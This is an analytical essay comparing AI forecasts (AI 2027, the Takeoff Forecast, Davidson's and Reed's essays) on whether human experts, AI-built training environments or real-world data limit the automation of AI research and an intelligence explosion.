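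The scenario counts better data as part of software progress and singles out huge libraries of training environments as progress that doesn't spread easily. A rival can copy a new algorithm once someone has explained it, but must obtain or rebuild a library of environments. All AI research is public under the agreement, so regulators would prefer companies to make progress that is hard to copy. Building environments could then become a larger part of AI development, though nobody would build them at full speed.

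*Introducing Plan A* is a long summary on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027. It discusses chip inspections, the pace of research and the division of future wealth, but doesn't mention contractors, demonstrations or training environments. The omission is understandable because the plan depends on controlling chips, but it leaves open whether the expert-level AIs of the 2030s learned their skills from people.

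People keep a role for longer in slower scenarios. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published by the think tank CFG in 2025, describes five scenarios, one of which is a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. In another, businesses take years to adopt AI because each serious use requires customisation, security reviews and staff training. Investors lose enthusiasm and stop funding enormous training facilities. A company in this world would have less to spend on experts and environments as well as on chips, and fewer customers whose work its AI could learn from.

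*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay rather than a scenario, makes a more direct case for slow change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so they think AI developers will have to learn from real use in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. On this view, simulated offices cannot replace learning from real use.

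| Scenario | Human data suppliers | AI-made data and environments | When people stop mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The people who wrote the internet; new text is running out | Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning replace new text | No date for data; AI could do AI research by 2027 |
| AI 2027 | About 20,000 full-time demonstrators in January 2027 | Synthetic data from late 2025; AI quickly builds environments from March 2027 | Demonstrators vanish after January 2027; the best researchers still matter in June |
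| AI 2040 | No mention in Alexander's summary | Large libraries of environments, which rivals can't easily copy | AI can do most white-collar jobs in the 2030s; people keep final authority until about 2040 |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Organisations that use AI, sector by sector | Can't replace learning from real use | No date; adoption takes decades |

### The forecasts against events

January 2027 is still a month away, so AI 2027's 20,000 demonstrators can't yet be compared with a real company's payroll, but spending has moved in that direction. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, averaging over $85 an hour. At that rate, it would pay about $550 million a year for the work of roughly 3,200 full-time staff. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends about seven times as much, but Mercor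 is only one supplier, and the scenario's date was still more than a year away. The comparison is loose because Mercor's contractors also write tasks and scoring rubrics, and Mercor sells to several AI companies.

AI-built environments arrived earlier than a reader of AI 2027 might expect. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an AI agent had created more than 1,800 environments for training its V3.2 model. The tasks were hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip that satisfies a long list of conditions. OpenBrain, the company in the scenario, doesn't start producing environments quickly until March 2027, but by then it is trying to teach research taste and how to coordinate a thousand AIs, which nobody can easily check.

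A 2025 discussion of Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* makes a similar distinction. Companies could already collect software tools from the internet, filter them and train models to use them, with little human work. According to *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, this was happening but did not "unlock massive value". The post itself mostly rejects the idea that much better environments would soon push AI progress above its existing trend. That trend was already fast enough to imply that within three years AI would complete half of the month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to verify. Environments had been improving all along, and the post expects them to keep progress going at about the same pace.

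AI 2027's developers have graded the scenario as a whole. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a standard test of bug fixing was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% the scenario predicted.

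The grade most relevant to data is the one for how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the speedup behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated it at the start. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. In the story, AI builds environments for research taste once it has automated coding, so a company that automated coding later than OpenBrain would have to keep buying data from paid experts for longer.

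### Sequences and rates

Writing a scenario helps show which developments have to come before others. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) recommends such scenarios for policy proposals because a plan that nobody has worked through concretely is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions. For training data, working through a scenario shows that AI can't train research taste without people until some grader can recognise good research, a dependency that an equation for total software progress can hide.

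Kokotajlo's record suggests that stories can anticipate developments well, though he also got many things wrong. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a rougher scenario that included models that reason in steps, more computing power used to answer harder questions, and training runs costing $100 million.

A scenario is much weaker evidence of how quickly one step follows another. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its authors say the forecast becomes much less grounded after that, and the whole handover from paid demonstrators to AI graders takes place in 2027. They think events that year could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. At those speeds, the two months between the paid recordings and the quickly built environments could be anything from 12 days to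 10 months.

The dates come partly from the takeoff supplement. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need to improve the software enough, then shortens that time to account for help from AI. It counts data as part of software, so it doesn't separately estimate how long a company needs to build a set of environments or to test whether they teach taste. A scenario can therefore place those environments in March even if nobody has estimated whether two months is enough time.

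Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of the scenario makes no specific adjustment for training data. If everything happens at 65% of the original pace, the two months become about three. They calculate that the takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid 2029, and they move it to between mid 2028 and mid 2030 because they expect training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly. But some steps could slow down more than others. Coding could be automated on schedule while a good grader for research taste takes two more years. A company would then have its superhuman coder but still be paying people to judge its research.

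## Forecasts in which AI soon builds its own training environments

How long a company with a superhuman coder would keep paying people to judge its research depends on what the coder still lacks. *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement on the takeoff in AI 2027, makes the most explicit quantitative case for a quick handover to AI, because it gives missing training environments their own probabilities and lengths of time.

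Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as its company's best coder. Using 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 copies at that speed for every human researcher it has. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the coder arrives in March 2027 and ask how soon the researcher follows.

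### What the coder might be missing

They first imagine that the company's human staff have to close the gap themselves, without the coder's help or any extra computing power for training. How long this takes depends on why the coder isn't already a researcher.

| What stands between coder and researcher | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None | None |
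| Environments that need no more compute than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) | 2.4 months |
| Environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |
| A scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) | 6 months |

The last column applies their speedups, which rise from 5 to 25 along the way, to the middle estimate in each row.

There might be no gap, because nobody is good at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. Long coding projects may already teach an AI to plan and to notice when it is stuck. If great scientists differ from great engineers mainly in what they know, an AI that codes well could lack only that knowledge.

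The forecast assigns 55% in total to missing environments. In the less demanding case, the work is to design, build and test them. In the more demanding case, large teams of AIs might have to practise on big research projects that last years of the AIs' subjective time, whereas the coder learned from medium-sized projects lasting months. Since the forecast assumes no extra training compute, the company has to wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute this training needs. That wait accounts for the extra three years, and a company that was still adding chips would wait less time.

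In the remaining 30% of cases, new environments would not be enough. Today's training methods may need too many examples, which matters more for a scientist working on something new than for an engineer. Or judging research may be so unlike running a test suite that companies need a different way to train AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect solving such a problem to take years, not decades. They cite game-playing AI, which by their count took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero.

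They add that most obstacles big enough to rule out a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have ruled out a superhuman coder in 2027. This is a fair point if the coder does arrive that early, but if it arrives in 2030, the delay suggests that some such obstacle exists.

### How four years become four months

If there is a gap, their median estimate for closing it is four human-only years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. The term "human-only" is slightly misleading. The staff may still use existing AI in fixed roles such as generating synthetic data, so the baseline includes some AI-made training material before any speedup applies.

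The speedup is 5 when the coder arrives and 25 when the researcher does. In between it rises exponentially, passing 11 at the halfway point. The first year's worth of human work then takes about 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18, which makes 145 days, or 0.4 years. In general, work that would take people H years takes

H × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ H / 10

With a constant speedup of 5, the same four years would take almost ten months. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the overall median to about 0.3 years, or just under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Their combined median was 0.55 years, with a high-end estimate of 2.1 years.

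The estimate of 5 is based on how faster coding would affect experiments. The company would still have to wait for experiments to run, so most of the gain would come from using scarce compute better. For example, the company could give all its chips to the most urgent project for a while, with an estimated gain of a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a run. Multiplying such factors gives 5.8, which is rounded down to 5.

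The forecast does not include environment building among its factors, but mentions afterwards that it might raise the total, since superhuman coders could cheaply build richer and more varied environments. It calculates a speedup for research that consists of running experiments, then applies it to a period that may consist largely of making training material. The true speedup for that work could be well above or below 5.

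The number 25 has weaker support. When they multiplied factors in the same way for the superhuman researcher, they got 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied instead on small surveys in which AI researchers guessed how much faster their companies would move with, for example, 30 sped-up copies of everyone. One survey had eight respondents and another had five. None of the survey questions they describe was about training data.

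### Which parts of the work are coding

The forecast thus assumes that designing, building, testing and grading environments will speed up about as much as the rest of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest what the environments might look like. An AI would manage a team of superhuman coders and get tasks such as these:

- replicate a published paper;
- improve on the best published result;
- predict the result of an experiment before it runs;
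- predict the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, using a model whose training data stops before then.

A lot of this work is engineering. Someone has to collect the papers, rebuild the software each one used, write the scoring code and close the loopholes, and a superhuman coder could do that for thousands of tasks at once. Some of the answers also exist already. For example, a company that wants its AI to practise predicting the results of experiments can use its own archive of past experiments.

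But the archive contains only experiments that somebody thought worth running, so it has no results for the ideas people passed over. Six months of AI research produces a limited number of breakthroughs, and somebody has to decide which results qualify. Improvements on a published result can be scored clearly, but a method that does best on a small benchmark may fail in a large training run, and checking this requires doing one.

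Testing the environments is slow for a similar reason. To learn whether an environment teaches research taste, the company has to train a model in it and see whether the model does better research. Suppose two years of human-only work consists of twelve months of coding, six months of test runs and six months of experts settling what good research looks like. If AI makes only the coding 100 times faster, the work still takes just over a year. To reach the forecast's 2.4 months, the company must also do the other twelve months of work about five times as fast.

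That seems achievable for the test runs, because the company could use smaller models and stop failed runs early, much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to do with other experiments. More AI workers would help only up to a point. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research. The experts' six months of work are harder to shorten unless AI can do the judging.

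Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a version of this objection in which gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and can't go any faster, so research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster. They reply that synthetic data will probably ease the shortage. They add that a company can get around a slow step by choosing better experiments, since making each one twice as valuable doubles progress even if nothing runs faster.

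That reply is right about arithmetic caps in general, and it would work well for an AI that already had superhuman taste. It is weaker for the step from coder to researcher, because the coder lacks the skill of choosing better experiments, which the new environments are supposed to teach.

### Access to real work

Access to real workplaces matters at the end of the forecast, when an AI that is vastly better than any human AI researcher has to become superhuman at everything else. It hardly matters for the earlier step from coder to researcher, which happens inside the AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat expanding to other fields as a fairly small part of the work. They expect many research skills to carry over, especially if the company trains its AI in environments designed to teach general skills. Their median estimate is that the whole last stage would take 95 years if humans did the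 research alone, which AI speedups of 250 to 2,000 times shorten to about two months.

With speedups that large, even a small share of work that isn't sped up can take most of the time. If 1% of those 95 years were spent collecting data in hospitals or factories at ordinary human speed, that work alone would take almost a year. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect a slow takeoff often place the obstacle at this stage, after AI research is automated. Someone could accept every number in the table above and still reject the forecast's date for superintelligence.

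### Whether grading carries over from coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves raise the most serious difficulty, which is that ground truth, a reliable answer to score against, seems really hard to get for research tasks. They write that this could be "a huge conceptual blocker". But coding has the same problem. A superhuman coder must write secure, clean code that does what the lead scientist intended, and no test suite can check all of that. A company that has such a coder must have found some way to train those skills, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think the same method might work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering". If it doesn't, they count the case as a scientific problem.

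A companion paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), lists the hurdles between doing well on a benchmark and being a superhuman coder. One is working from a vague project description with no tests supplied. Lifland thought this would take six months of progress at the 2024 rate, Jurkovic thought three, and two FutureSearch forecasters thought about 18. However long it takes, the company must by definition clear this hurdle before it has a superhuman coder, so it will have made some progress on grading by then.

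The drawback of this guarantee is that a company could reach very high coding ability long before it meets the definition. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this is happening. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task (timed by how long people need) that an AI completes at a given success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's standard task set. The author had expected a factor of about four.

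The gap may be even wider for ordinary work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Redwood Research estimates a difference of only two or three times between METR's tasks and randomly chosen internal ones. Naam's comparison uses extrapolated horizons and a stricter success rate, so the size of this second gap is unsettled.

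Both comparisons suggest that grading methods don't carry over easily. If they did, AI should be improving at hard-to-check work almost as fast as at easy-to-check work, but it doesn't seem to be, even within software. An AI with such gaps isn't a superhuman coder yet, so the delay would come before the forecast's superhuman coder arrives instead of after.

### What the forecasters have changed since

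The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the model that has no separate input for data. The old page now carries a warning that its numbers rely substantially on intuitive judgment. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for estimating some of them, which Lifland roughly extrapolated to the later milestones.

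The new model uses more data, but it leaves out the human-only years and the four possible reasons for a gap. A reader who thinks missing environments are the most likely obstacle can no longer raise the probability of that obstacle, or lengthen the two years, to see how the forecast changes.

Lifland and Jurkovic also reported a bug in the companion forecast's code. The bug overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived, and moved the coder's median arrival date by about nine months. The same mistake would hardly affect the step from coder to researcher. Halfway between speedups of 5 and 25, the corrected formula gives 10.8 and the faulty one gives 11.2.

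For most of 2026, the forecasters thought events were moving more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. They changed their minds in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. From METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to such a speedup by November.

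All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September, close to the original supplement's date of July 2027.

The new dates are little help in predicting who will build the environments, because an estimate of the overall pace can't separate the effect of better training material from that of faster coding or more experiments. Tadepalli thinks growth in compute for experiments probably drove part of the acceleration. P-Zero Research has more direct evidence. In its preliminary results, which the AI Futures Project reported in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on a test of research taste. If that holds up, the 15% chance that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave to there being no gap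 looks too low. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, which are the research tasks a coder could most easily build environments for anyway.

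## The view that data shortages slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it

Kokotajlo and Lifland treat missing training material as a gap that a company closes once, on the way to a superhuman AI researcher. But an AI that is better at research than its teachers can't learn much more from recordings of them, and it will soon use methods that no person has explained. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought about this later period, Tom Davidson looked for data shortages that could stop a software intelligence explosion and found two that he takes seriously. He thinks that both would slow the explosion, but that it would still accelerate.

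In the essay, Davidson argues only that anyone who already expects progress to accelerate should not give up that view because of data shortages. He does not argue that progress will accelerate.

### Why the amount of data matters least

Training sets have grown by orders of magnitude, and this can't go on while computing power grows slowly, because processing more data takes more compute. Davidson replies that software progress means training needs less data. He adds that a very fast explosion would probably require companies to cut the compute they use for training, so their training sets might even shrink.

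One could object that companies found those efficiency gains by running more and more experiments, which also need data. Davidson answers that experiments need their own compute but can share data. For example, a company comparing 500 versions of a training algorithm can train all of them on the same text and tasks. This answer holds for experiments on algorithms but works less well for experiments on data, because a company has to build some environments of a new kind before it can test whether they teach planning.

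He thinks one large increase in the amount of data is possible. A model may take hundreds or thousands of steps on a task before it receives a single score, and scoring each step would teach it much more per task. He expects this to be a one-time gain that wouldn't drive the explosion. Scoring each step also requires a grader that can judge half-finished work.

### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's first serious worry is data quality. He uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of an expert designing a machine learning experiment is at the ceiling, and so is an environment in which a model must rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration is below it. He admits the concept is vague, partly because it is unclear how much processing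 still counts as "easily".

In his account, past improvements have only moved data up towards this ceiling. Filtering removes text far below it, and other techniques make more of the text close to it. Companies now pay for material very near the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at around $150 an hour, to build financial models as demonstrations. The startup Mechanize turns real software systems into difficult environments. In both cases the skill already existed, in a person's head or in a working program, and the company only had to extract it.

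Once AI has learned all it can from existing data, it has to make better data than any it has seen. One way is the amplification described earlier, in which a model thinks for a long time and its successor trains on the result. This uses compute, which is scarce during a software explosion. The publication Transformer reported guesses that AI companies already spend around 20% of their compute on generating data. If that share rose to 60%, the compute left for everything else would halve.

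Davidson expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the ceiling. He also gives a reason to think the slowdown would be small. Data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter very much.

METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed seems to support him, but only weakly. METR attributes most of the gain to AI's help with research, and data shortages could be slowing progress while that help speeds it up by more. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, which a test can often score, so it is poor evidence about skills such as research taste.

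In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that public datasets for the first stage of training, on internet text, improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do that work without being experts in anything else, so he expects an AI that is good at machine learning research to do it too. This suggests that AI could automate today's data work, but Davidson thinks filtering will stop being enough above the ceiling, so synthetic data would have to make up the difference there.

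### Checking work that no person could do

Davidson doesn't think the limits of human expertise will stop AI progress, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build training environments for tasks they couldn't do themselves, and a model's successful attempts at those tasks are better than any demonstration the experts could have recorded.

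Mathematics shows how far the method can go. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours this autumn. No person could have demonstrated the solution to the models, because the problem was unsolved.

Patel thinks AI research suits this method even better than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe works, which they can measure by testing how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. He used to be a sceptic, and in July Transformer quoted him as suspecting that AI would need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field. By November, after watching AI's progress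 in areas with checkable answers, he expected superintelligence by 2030.

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that somebody has to define the measure, and that defining one a model can't game takes data and environments. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that some good measures don't depend on any particular training method. One could test how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that has seen only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Those tests would be hard to fake, but the second would be very expensive because each new training method would need its own model trained from scratch on old texts.

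The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the amount of compute that checking requires. Checking a proof takes little compute, but checking a change to a training algorithm takes a training run. Even if checking a solution always needs less insight than finding one, it could still use most of the compute.

These points are consistent with Davidson's claim, which is only that progress above the ceiling is possible and harder, but they affect how much harder it is. If each generation's ideas need larger or longer tests than the last generation's, the added difficulty won't stay the same from step to step.

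### The paradigm tax

The other shortage Davidson takes seriously is in coverage. He guesses that once a company's AIs match its human researchers, software progress would be up to about three times as fast as before, because people and AIs working together get much more done than either group would alone.

When AI reaches that point, its copies will far outnumber human researchers, work faster and have more knowledge. But it will probably still be bad at learning from few examples. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Their grasp of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, comes from training on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, because the original paper alone would not have been enough.

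If AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, there will be no tutorials or forum answers about it. If AI also invents better programming languages and new ways of organising research, the environments that people built around the old ones will lose much of their value. The AI will therefore be less capable with the new technique than it was with the old one, a loss called the paradigm tax. Davidson thinks AI could match human researchers for a while, speed up progress, and then fall below them again because of its own inventions.

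An AI could write up what it has invented, but Davidson thinks this would help less than one might expect, since understanding a technique deeply is harder than discovering it. He notes that people understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. To teach an inefficient learner, AI would have to write a whole literature applying the new idea in many different settings. That is possible, but it would take compute that today's AI research doesn't need to use, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

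A company could reject any new technique that isn't worth the trouble. Davidson replies that this also slows progress, because the company then searches a smaller set of ideas.

The size of the slowdown depends on how unfamiliar the new techniques are. Patel gives an example that suggests it would be small. Before the Transformer paper appeared in 2017, researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If most big advances combine known parts like this, the old literature still covers those parts. The slowdown would be much greater for a technique with no familiar parts.

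### Whether the tax comes due too early

Davidson describes the tax in two slightly different ways. In his summary, each new paradigm requires about the same extra effort because it has no existing literature. In the body of the essay, companies improve sample efficiency, synthetic data or models' ability to learn from material in their prompts until AI can master a new technique without human writing, after which the tax no longer applies. The two accounts are consistent if the tax recurs with each new technique until AI becomes a good enough learner.

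In the long run, AI might even have an advantage over people. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that people also have to work to learn new techniques, and nobody can have ten years' experience with a new one. AI could read everything written about the technique, and thousands of copies could practise it at once.

The explosion is more likely to stall near its start. The handicap from scarce data is close to zero at first, because most of the techniques in use are human ones. It then grows for a time as AI's inventions replace those techniques, whereas Davidson's argument that progress keeps accelerating assumes that the handicap stays about the same. Better sample efficiency would end the handicap, but AI has to achieve that improvement while the handicap is making it weaker.

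A reader commenting on the newsletter version of Forethought's essay goes further, seeing a good chance that an accelerating explosion without growing compute is difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The reader argues that research taste is critical to progress, and that keeping it current as methods change requires learning from few examples. An AI trained on fifteen years of human papers might have excellent taste in the methods they cover but poor taste in methods developed last month.

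Davidson partly answers this in his essay, where he considers a similar objection. At the start of the explosion, people would keep doing the parts of research with the least training data, since their advantage is greatest there. Without people, AI would have to rely on constant testing and a great deal of thinking. This would slow research considerably, but he thinks AI's other strengths would make up for it. He expects human experts to remain useful until fairly far into the explosion.

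Human guidance helps, but human taste also goes out of date. A researcher who needs several months to develop a feel for a new architecture can't guide AI if a new one appears every few weeks instead of every few years. People could therefore help most in the early months, which is also when the tax is rising. Whether that is long enough depends on how soon AI's sample efficiency improves, and Davidson acknowledges that it is unclear how much it has improved so far in language model training.

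Reed is more pessimistic about solving the data shortage through better sample efficiency. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms than at other research. If human-level sample efficiency needs a new paradigm, it could therefore take a long time to arrive. But an AI that rarely invents paradigms would also rarely be slowed by a lack of data on them, because it would keep using techniques that people have written about. Its progress would depend on how much those techniques can still be improved.

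### Whether the handicap is equal at every step

Davidson argues that a data shortage need not stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. He imagines one in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage makes everything take 50% longer, the two steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Above the ceiling, neither step can use better human data, so he sees no reason why the lack of it would slow the second step more.

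He also considers the possibility that the ceiling strengthens acceleration. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, the historical trend already includes that rising difficulty. After the ceiling the difficulty stops rising, so progress would accelerate more than forecasts imply. He leans towards the simpler version, a single slowdown, because extracting data and constructing it from scratch seem to him quite different kinds of work.

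Human data is equally absent from both steps, but replacing it may take more compute in the second. Suppose each generation of AI has to practise on tasks twice as long as the last generation's. With the same compute, a company gets half as many attempts, unless better software halves the compute needed to run the model. If software keeps up, the handicap from lacking human data stays constant, as Davidson assumes. If it doesn't, the handicap grows. In his example, progress could still accelerate even if the handicap grew a lot, because the second step is so much shorter than the first. In the simulation he built with Houlden, a small increase could end the acceleration, because at the median settings each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

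Davidson treats a similar problem involving compute differently. Some algorithms work better the more compute a company trains with, so growing compute may account for part of the measured progress in algorithms. He says in the September essay that if progress would have been half as fast with constant compute, the estimate of r should also be halved, which could well prevent an explosion. By November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he thought the real effect was probably small. Human expertise may also have inflated the measured r, and losing that expertise might lower r instead of just making each step longer.

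Suppose each doubling of research has produced 1.2 doublings of software (r = 1.2), and that 0.4 of these came from tapping human expertise. If AI can get the same 0.4 by using more time and compute, r stays at 1.2 and Davidson is right. If AI-made data yields only 0.2, r falls to 1.0 and software doublings stop getting faster. His argument about the missing human stock doesn't determine which would happen.

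A reader commenting on an Epoch AI article argues that for five years, whenever progress seemed about to slow, companies found a new source of improvement. They used internet text first, then human ratings, then training environments, then more computation at the time of answering. The reader thinks many of these are now approaching diminishing returns, and expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments for every aspect of knowledge work by the time AI research is automated. Automated researchers would then have to improve on all of that, which the reader considers one of the main reasons not to expect an explosion from software alone.

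The same history can support Davidson, since a new source of data turned up every time. He makes a similar point about 2025, when reinforcement learning made up for the shortage of good internet text. He uses the example to explain that his two handicaps are reasons to expect slower progress, but that something else may outweigh them. Still, text, ratings and environments all drew heavily on people, so this history is limited evidence about a period when people have little left to teach AI.

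### How much slower, and when

Davidson expects the slowdowns to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the explosion. In his example, that means less than ten months instead of five. He doesn't derive this limit from a model, and the 50% in the example is only an illustration, so both numbers are best read as his judgment. Even a doubling would be small next to the range of 2 to 32 that he and Houlden give for the speedup at the start of the explosion.

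He thinks data shortages could matter much more before the explosion, when a lack of training material for the many kinds of work in AI research might significantly delay automating that research. A forecaster could accept his whole argument about the explosion and still expect it to start late.

Since September, Davidson has come to expect an intelligence explosion to start sooner. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had realised, and that full automation is closer than he thought. He doesn't discuss data there, but a long delay from missing data is less plausible if automation is nearly complete.

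He changed his mind less about whether progress will then accelerate, which he says "could still go either way". Anthropic's progress sped up although its training compute didn't grow any faster, and he takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of compute shortages, that extra research labour barely helps. This evidence doesn't settle whether compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and he names compute as the main remaining doubt. He still held that data shortages would not stop an explosion in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast conversation with his colleague James Tillman released the same day. He is nearly as confident about what would follow an explosion, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year.

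## The view that real-world data is a hard limit

Davidson's guess that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year assumes that an intelligence explosion would produce an AI that can learn a new trade quickly. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects instead that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would score better and better on its company's tests, but that the gains wouldn't carry over to work outside. Reed calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

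He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the material their models would need to practise most things. A better learning algorithm can't help without data to learn from, and simulations can't replace that data because they leave out what people in the real world know and want. He concludes that the missing data will appear only as AI is used throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

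### Two steps that data could delay

The need for real-world data could delay the automation of AI research, or it could delay the later step from automated AI research to an AI that is superhuman at everything. Reed's essay is about the later step and assumes that AI can already do all AI research.

In his interview with Transformer, he extended this view to automating AI research. That work includes coordinating dozens of projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and producing chips, and much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. The argument is weaker here because a company can record its own researchers and study its own clusters. Reed's essay also makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Other companies produce the chips, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI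 to make them.

Reed quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating an AI lab as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. The remark could apply to either step.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a conclusion like Reed's for different reasons. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in 2025 that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, and a better technical design can't remove them. Data is only one of these obstacles, along with safety rules and slow organisational change. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They forecast slow change even if AI's abilities keep improving.

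Patel's view has changed a lot. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI, which people have been trying to do for most of a century. In June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he left the question open, and by November he expected superintelligence by 2030.

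Reed also credits Patel with the view that an intelligence explosion must come through broad deployment. Patel made a weaker claim in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that AIs doing different jobs and pooling what they learn might produce something like an intelligence explosion, even if AI never causes one by improving its own software.

| | Does data limit the automation of AI research? | Does data limit the step to general superintelligence? |
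|---|---|---|
| Reed | Yes, it slows it | Yes; this is his central claim |
| Bradley, as Reed quotes him | Labs depend on the outside world | Labs depend on the outside world |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not part of their argument | Yes, as one of several outside limits |
| Patel | Doubted in 2025 that AI with weak learning could do the research; far more optimistic by November 2026 | Expected learning on the job to matter most, but never said it was the only way |
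| Davidson | It might cause a significant delay | Only briefly in competitive industries |

### Practice and missing records

Reed illustrates how much AI depends on existing records by asking how well it would code today if the internet had never existed but researchers and computing power were the same. He guesses that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data. Ten billion hours would occupy five million people full time for a year, 250 times the workforce of demonstrators in AI 2027. Reed thinks AI lacks comparable records for most work other than coding.

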